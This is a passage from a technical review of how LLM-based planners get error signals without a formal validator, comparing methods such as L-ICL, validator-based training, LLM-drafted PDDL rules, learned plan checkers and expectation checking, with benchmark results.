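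In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models made the opposite mistake of declaring the task unsolvable only once, so their claims that no plan existed were nearly always true. Newer models may make this mistake more often. In the step-by-step simulator described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up on six Blocksworld problems, at least four of which had solutions.

The researchers deliberately chose models without reasoning training (two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the 8.9% is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. They cite one earlier result for a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. For their benchmark of tool-using agents, Sun and colleagues created more everyday unsolvable tasks by withholding information, adding contradictory demands or removing a required tool.

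Models may improve more slowly at recognising that no plan can work than at checking a given plan. Checking a plan requires following only one sequence of states, while showing that every plan fails requires reasoning about all the states that any sequence could reach. Huang and colleagues' statistical analysis of their ACPBench results put questions about single steps and plan validity in one group and questions about what is reachable in another. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on the first group but did little for the second.

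Qwen3.5-27B validated plans with 93.1% accuracy, but it scored 56.9% on whether a fact could ever become true and 6.9% on whether an action could ever become possible. When Huang and colleagues put the complete set of reachable facts into the prompt, leaving the model little to do except look up the answer, its score on the questions about facts rose to 70%.

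## Error signals when no validator is available

Models still miss many plan errors on their own, so a planning loop without a validator has to get its error signals from somewhere else. A person can write rules for detecting errors by hand, as Bui and colleagues did for SAGE, but each new kind of task will need new rules. Researchers have therefore tried using a validator only in training, having a language model write the rules, and replacing the validator with a learned checker. All of these approaches still use some knowledge from outside the model, though the amount varies widely.

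### Corrections prepared in advance

A developer may have a simulator while preparing a system but not when people use it. L-ICL (localized in-context learning), which Aditya Kumar and William Cohen describe in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, suits this case. Its prompt describes each kind of reasoning step as a Python function but leaves out the code. For example, one function takes a position in a maze and returns the possible moves from there. The model has to work out each answer itself and write it in a format that a program can read.

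The developer then improves the prompt with practice problems:

1. The model writes a plan for a practice problem.
2. A simulator runs the plan and finds the first impossible action.
3. The simulator supplies the correct answer for that step, and a program adds it to the prompt as a small example.
4. The process repeats with more problems, usually 30 to 60, and then the prompt stays fixed.

If the model tried to move east through a wall from position (3, 4), the new example would show that `get_applicable_actions((3, 4))` returns `['move_north', 'move_south']`. When the finished prompt is used, the model answers once and receives no feedback.

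The table below gives DeepSeek V3's results on 100 problems of each kind, with 60 practice problems for L-ICL. It uses "executable" for plans that Kumar and Cohen call "valid", and "valid" for those they call "successful". The first column shows the best executability that any competing method reached.

| Task | Best other method: executable | L-ICL prompt without corrections: executable | With corrections: executable | With corrections: valid |
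|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 59% | 40% | 89% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 7% | 20% | 40% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout, no boxes | 25% | 21% | 63% | 49% |
| Sokoban, one box | 36% | 19% | 46% | 20% |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 51% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

One competing method gave DeepSeek V3 feedback from a simulator at inference time, but the model still produced valid plans for only 45% of the 8×8 grids. Another put up to 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems in the prompt and reached 9%. About 2,000 characters of corrections did far better, presumably because the model would have got most steps of a complete solution right anyway.

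The corrections did less for reaching the goal. In Sokoban, an example can teach the model that a push is possible. It can't convey that the push will leave the box in a corner, where no later action can move it. (In the grids, mazes and Sokoban, the examples could also correct the first move that was possible but not the best, so they contained some of a planner's knowledge as well as a simulator's.)

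Some of what the model learned carried over to larger problems. Corrections from 120 mazes of 10×10 raised its success on 15×15 mazes from 9% to 49%. Transfer between kinds of task was less consistent. Examples about not leaving the board helped on other tasks, but examples about a particular arrangement of walls did not. A developer with a new kind of task would therefore still need a simulator for it during preparation.

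### Training on VAL's verdicts

Training can also put a validator's verdicts into the model itself. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten planning domains. It first made one pass through problems with plans written by a conventional planner. After that, it wrote three plans for each problem, and VAL's output determined the reward for each:

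| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1.0 |
| Readable plan that doesn't reach the goal | 0.1 |
| Unmet precondition | −0.1 |
| Unreadable plan or other failure | 0 |

Training makes plans that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If one plan is valid, one misses the goal and one breaks a precondition, the average is 0.33, so only the valid plan becomes more likely. If all three fail in the same way, the model has nothing to learn from. The first pass was necessary because the model hardly ever earned a reward without it.

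Half a pass of training with these rewards raised the share of valid plans from 51.9% to 80.1% on new problems from the same ten domains. The finished model scored 78.1%, compared with 72.2% for a model trained for three passes to copy the planner's plans in the same compact format. Copying plans in ordinary PDDL scored higher than both, at 82.9%. Results varied widely by domain. Training with the rewards produced 92% valid plans in Blocksworld, compared with 4% for copying, but 14% in a domain about parking cars, compared with 62% for copying.

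None of these models solved any of the 500 problems from two domains that they hadn't trained on. Their plans were readable and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the models seem to have learned something general about preconditions without learning how to reach an unfamiliar goal. The experiment used only one very small model and ten training domains. Larger models probably don't fail so completely, since Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on renamed tasks.

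Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, used VAL as a filter. The task was replanning in Blocksworld after something unexpected had changed the state. Qwen3-14B, reasoning at length, got up to eight attempts at each of 32 problems, and VAL accepted a plan for 24 of them. Salas then trained the same model to produce those 24 plans directly, without reasoning first. On 80 new problems, the results were:

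| Version of Qwen3-14B | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 1 of 80 |
| With reasoning, before training | 30 of 80 |
| Without reasoning, after training | 57 of 80 |

The trained model took about 1/56 as long to answer as the reasoning version. Repeating the training with eight other random seeds gave between 45 and 70 valid plans, so luck in a single training run can't explain the improvement. But every test problem had five or six blocks, like the training problems, and Salas didn't test the model on other planning domains.

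Salas also tested whether VAL was needed to choose the training plans. In one comparison, Qwen picked the plan it judged best for each of the 24 problems, and 20 of its choices were valid. In the first training run, training on VAL's choices produced 102 valid plans out of 160, while training on Qwen's produced 69. In eight further runs, VAL's choices did clearly better twice and Qwen's once, and five runs showed no clear difference.

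The validator was still necessary. All 24 problems were in the set because VAL had accepted a plan for each one, and 13 of them had only one candidate to choose from. Without VAL, the set would also have included the eight problems that Qwen never solved, each with an invalid plan. Salas also keeps VAL after training because the trained model still failed on more than a quarter of the problems and couldn't flag which ones.

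### Rules written by a language model

If nobody has written formal rules for a task, a language model can draft them from a description, and a planner or validator can then use the draft. But as with any validator, the guarantee covers only the drafted rules.

Suppose a model drafts the Blocksworld rules but leaves out the rule that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up. In the three-block example, C is on A and the goal is to have A on B.

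| Plan | VAL with the correct rules | VAL with the draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A, stack A on B | Invalid: A is not clear | Valid |
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Valid | Valid |

VAL's results in the right-hand column are correct under the draft rules, because both plans follow those rules and end with A on B. A planner working from the draft would probably return the first plan, since it is shorter. Trying again wouldn't help, because a missing precondition lets the same error through every time, whereas a language model that judges plans may miss an error on one attempt and catch it on the next.

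The opposite mistake, including a precondition that the real task doesn't have, is easier to notice. The planner may find no plan at all, in which case the user at least knows that something is wrong.

In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters. Their system gets an English description of a task and the names and main parameters of the actions, but not their preconditions or effects. A language model writes both PDDL files, and tools report syntax errors and run the planner Fast Downward. A language model prompted separately as a critic reads the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense.

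After the system finishes, a hidden simulator with the correct rules runs the plan. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 106 problems from four domains.

| Method | No plan found | Plan failed in the simulator | Valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 5 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder without any feedback | 19 | 19 | 68 |
| Model writes the plan itself, with reasoning | – | 27 | 79 |

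Without the critic, Fast Downward found plans for 101 problems, and 28 of those plans didn't work. All 28 had satisfied the drafted rules. With the critic, the number fell to nine out of 104. (One or two of the nine may be the fault of another step, in which a language model converts the plan into the simulator's format. It spoiled about 2% of plans known to be correct.)

Most of the critic's benefit came from a domain that Laule and colleagues invented, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description doesn't mention that a ring underneath another one can't be removed. Models often left this out of the rules, so the planner pulled rings from the bottom of a pile. The critic could catch this error because it judged the plan as a physical task, and the number of ring problems solved rose from 12 to 28 out of 30. In the Tower of Hanoi, the system solved 15 of 20 problems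 with the critic and 17 without it.

So a language model's informal judgement, which the Arizona State group considers unreliable, caught errors that a formal check could not catch. How well this works depends on the model. With Gemma 4 as both planner and critic, 31 of the 96 plans it found failed in the simulator even after the critic's review. GPT-5's attempts to translate plans for the program NuSMV had the same weakness.

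Drafting rules has a clear advantage on large problems because the planner does the searching. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced no valid plans for problems with more than 100 objects when it wrote the plans itself, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. On average, PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens.

Another way to limit the damage is to have people write the domain rules and have the model write only the task file. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models to write task files and then added a repair loop. If the file is unreadable or the planner finds no plan, a program turns the error report into instructions for a small edit, up to five times. The table shows the share of readable files for which the planner found a plan, on 1,000 problems from 13 domains.

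| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | With repairs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

The repairs added little except in GPT-OSS-20B, which fine-tuning made worse. They also stop as soon as the planner succeeds, whether or not the model has got the task right. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model omits the connection between two places in a delivery problem. The planner reports that the truck can't get through, and the model adds the connection. This repair was correct because the road existed. If there had been no road, the planner would have failed in the same way, and the same repair would have led to a plan that uses a nonexistent road.

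The benchmark contains only tasks that have a solution, so it couldn't be used to test for this problem, but there is a hint of it in the results for GPT-OSS-20B. Repairs brought the model's share of solvable files back to the original level, but their overlap with the correct facts was only 31.5%, down from 39.9% before fine-tuning.

### Learning from good plans

A checker can also learn from examples what good plans look like. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such a checker for plans that call a series of software tools, such as one that downloads a video and another that extracts its sound. Each tool accepts and produces certain types of data, so one tool can follow another only if the types match. This requirement is much like a precondition, and a simple program can check it.

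Matching types don't make a plan correct, however. In one of the researchers' examples, a plan creates a poster and a chart and then sends each to the tool meant for the other. Both are images, so the types match, and every step reads well by itself.

GNNVerifier represents a plan as a graph, with a node for each tool call and an arrow for each connection. A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows, gives the plan an overall score and estimates the risk that each node or arrow is wrong. To train it, Hao and colleagues took correct plans and damaged them by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps, or merging several steps into one. Each kind of damage carries a penalty. A plan with total penalty c has a target score of

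e^(−c/τ),

where τ is a constant, so an undamaged plan should score 1 and a badly damaged one close to 0. If a new plan scores too low, the language model may replace tools or insert steps at the places marked as risky. The system keeps the new version only if its score is higher.

The table shows how often GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan, on 500 requests from each dataset. Each plan could be revised once.

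| Dataset | No revision | GPT-4o reviews its own plan | Type errors reported | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| DailyLife | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

The learned checker clearly beat the type check on three datasets and matched it on the fourth. GPT-4o's reviews of its own plans lowered the score every time. The measure probably exaggerates the drop in DailyLife, because the revised plans used almost the same tools and mostly differed in how they connected them. Some of those connections may have worked even though they didn't match the reference.

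GNNVerifier needs no formal goal or simulator, but it does need the types for every tool and 3,000 requests with correct plans for each dataset. A new set of tools would presumably require new plans. The checker may also miss kinds of error that its training didn't include. For instance, none of the damaged plans had two files of the same type swapped, as in the poster example.

### Comparing results with expectations

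A robot or software agent can get an error signal from what happens when it acts. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the model writes up to five actions at once and predicts the observation after each. If the observation fits the prediction, the agent goes on to the next action. If not, it discards the remaining actions, and the model writes new ones based on the current observation.

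In one example, a robot tries to pick up a pear that isn't there. The model predicted that the robot would be holding a pear, but the next image shows an empty gripper. Without a check that compares the two, the robot would continue to the sofa with nothing to deliver.

For text, the program compares the embeddings of the two sentences and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. For images, the model that wrote the plan also checks whether the picture fits. The agent skips the check for actions whose results the model can't predict, such as looking around. These actions made up about 60% of the total. The table gives average scores out of 100 in two text simulators and in EB-Habitat, a household simulator with images.

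| Simulator | One action at a time | Up to five, unchecked | Up to five, with expectations | Tokens used with expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 65% |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 69% |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 71% |

The last column shows values relative to choosing one action at a time. Checking expectations kept the accuracy of that slower method while using about two-thirds of the resources, so it improved efficiency more than error detection.

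Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that replanned only when the simulator reported a failed action. The version that used expectations scored 3.7 points higher in ALFWorld and 5.2 points higher in ScienceWorld, so expectations may reveal problems that produce no error message. The evidence is weak, though, because the ALFWorld gain amounts to only five tasks out of 134.

To test the checker, two people labelled 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each simulator. On text, its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives it found) were both above 96%. On images, precision was 89% and recall was 87%. Text simulators describe results in a few standard phrases, which probably makes the comparison easier. With images, noticing that nothing has changed after a failed action is easier than judging whether a successful action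 had the right effect.

Of these substitutes, expectation checking needs the least outside knowledge. It requires an observation after each action, but no rules, reference plans or formal goal. It also checks the least, since the model writes the expectations and, if it has misunderstood the task, events can go as expected and still be wrong. A robot asked for a boiled egg might expect to crack the egg into a pan, and the check would pass when it did. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the check comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

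### What wrong feedback does

A substitute for a validator will sometimes be wrong. Kumar and Cohen tested how much harm such errors do in L-ICL. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned routes through 10×10 mazes using corrections from 60 practice problems. In some versions, they altered a fixed share of the corrections at random by adding an impossible move, removing a possible one, or replacing one move with another. In another version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections after being given the map.

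| Source of the corrections | Executable | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 57% | 55% |
| Simulator, 10% altered | 51% | 48% |
| Simulator, 20% altered | 47% | 46% |
| Simulator, 50% altered | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 35% |

Performance fell gradually. With 100 mazes per row, the drop from 57% to 51% could be due to chance, but the drop to 36% is too large for that. Sonnet's corrections were about as useful as the simulator's with half of them altered, but this doesn't mean half of Sonnet's were wrong. Its errors may have followed a pattern, and consistent errors could mislead the planning model more than random ones.

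Another of their experiments gives a useful comparison. With the same model and the same kind of maze, they added correct examples from randomly chosen positions, including ones where the model had made no mistake. This gave 51% valid plans. So accurate examples that weren't aimed at any error did better than well-aimed examples that were often wrong. (Aim mattered much more when the prompt didn't include a map. There, random correct examples gave 8% and corrections of the first error gave 30%.)

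In every row of the table, including the one for Sonnet, a simulator still ran the plan and found the first impossible move, and only the content of the correction changed. These tests therefore don't show that L-ICL can do without a simulator. Models have often been better at fixing an error than at finding it, so the tests leave out what may be the harder part of the task.

Feedback from a poor checker can also be worse than none. When Hao and colleagues replaced their graph network with a simpler one that processed each step mostly in isolation, one of their planners had an accuracy of 33.0% on the HuggingFace requests, compared with 41.2% without any checking. On the Multimedia requests, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 57% without checking.

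In *PLAN-AND-PATCH*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a setup in which a model has to locate the error. One model writes a complete plan, and a second, Qwen3-8B, carries it out in a text simulator. If the run ends without reaching the goal, Qwen3-8B reads the plan and the simulator's responses and chooses which steps to change. The first model then rewrites only those steps. Qwen3-8B was prompted to choose the steps, with no special training for the task.

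For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the steps with access to a correct plan. The researchers tried both ways of choosing steps on 175 failed plans, with the same explanation of the error attached, and ran each repaired plan from the beginning. For the planning model, they tested both an ordinary language model and a diffusion model, which fills in many words at once and can use the text on both sides of a gap.

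| Planning model | Steps chosen using a correct plan | Steps chosen by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 29.1% repaired | 17.1% repaired |
| Ordinary | 29.7% repaired | 21.1% repaired |

Choosing the wrong steps therefore lost one model 12 points and the other 8.6. But even with a correct plan as a guide, more than two-thirds of the repairs failed, perhaps because the model carrying out the plan made mistakes. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Qwen3-8B in that role on ALFWorld, using the diffusion model's original plans unchanged, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 96.3%. Most of the failures had come from Qwen3-8B's execution, so a detector that looked for faults in the plan would often have rewritten correct steps.
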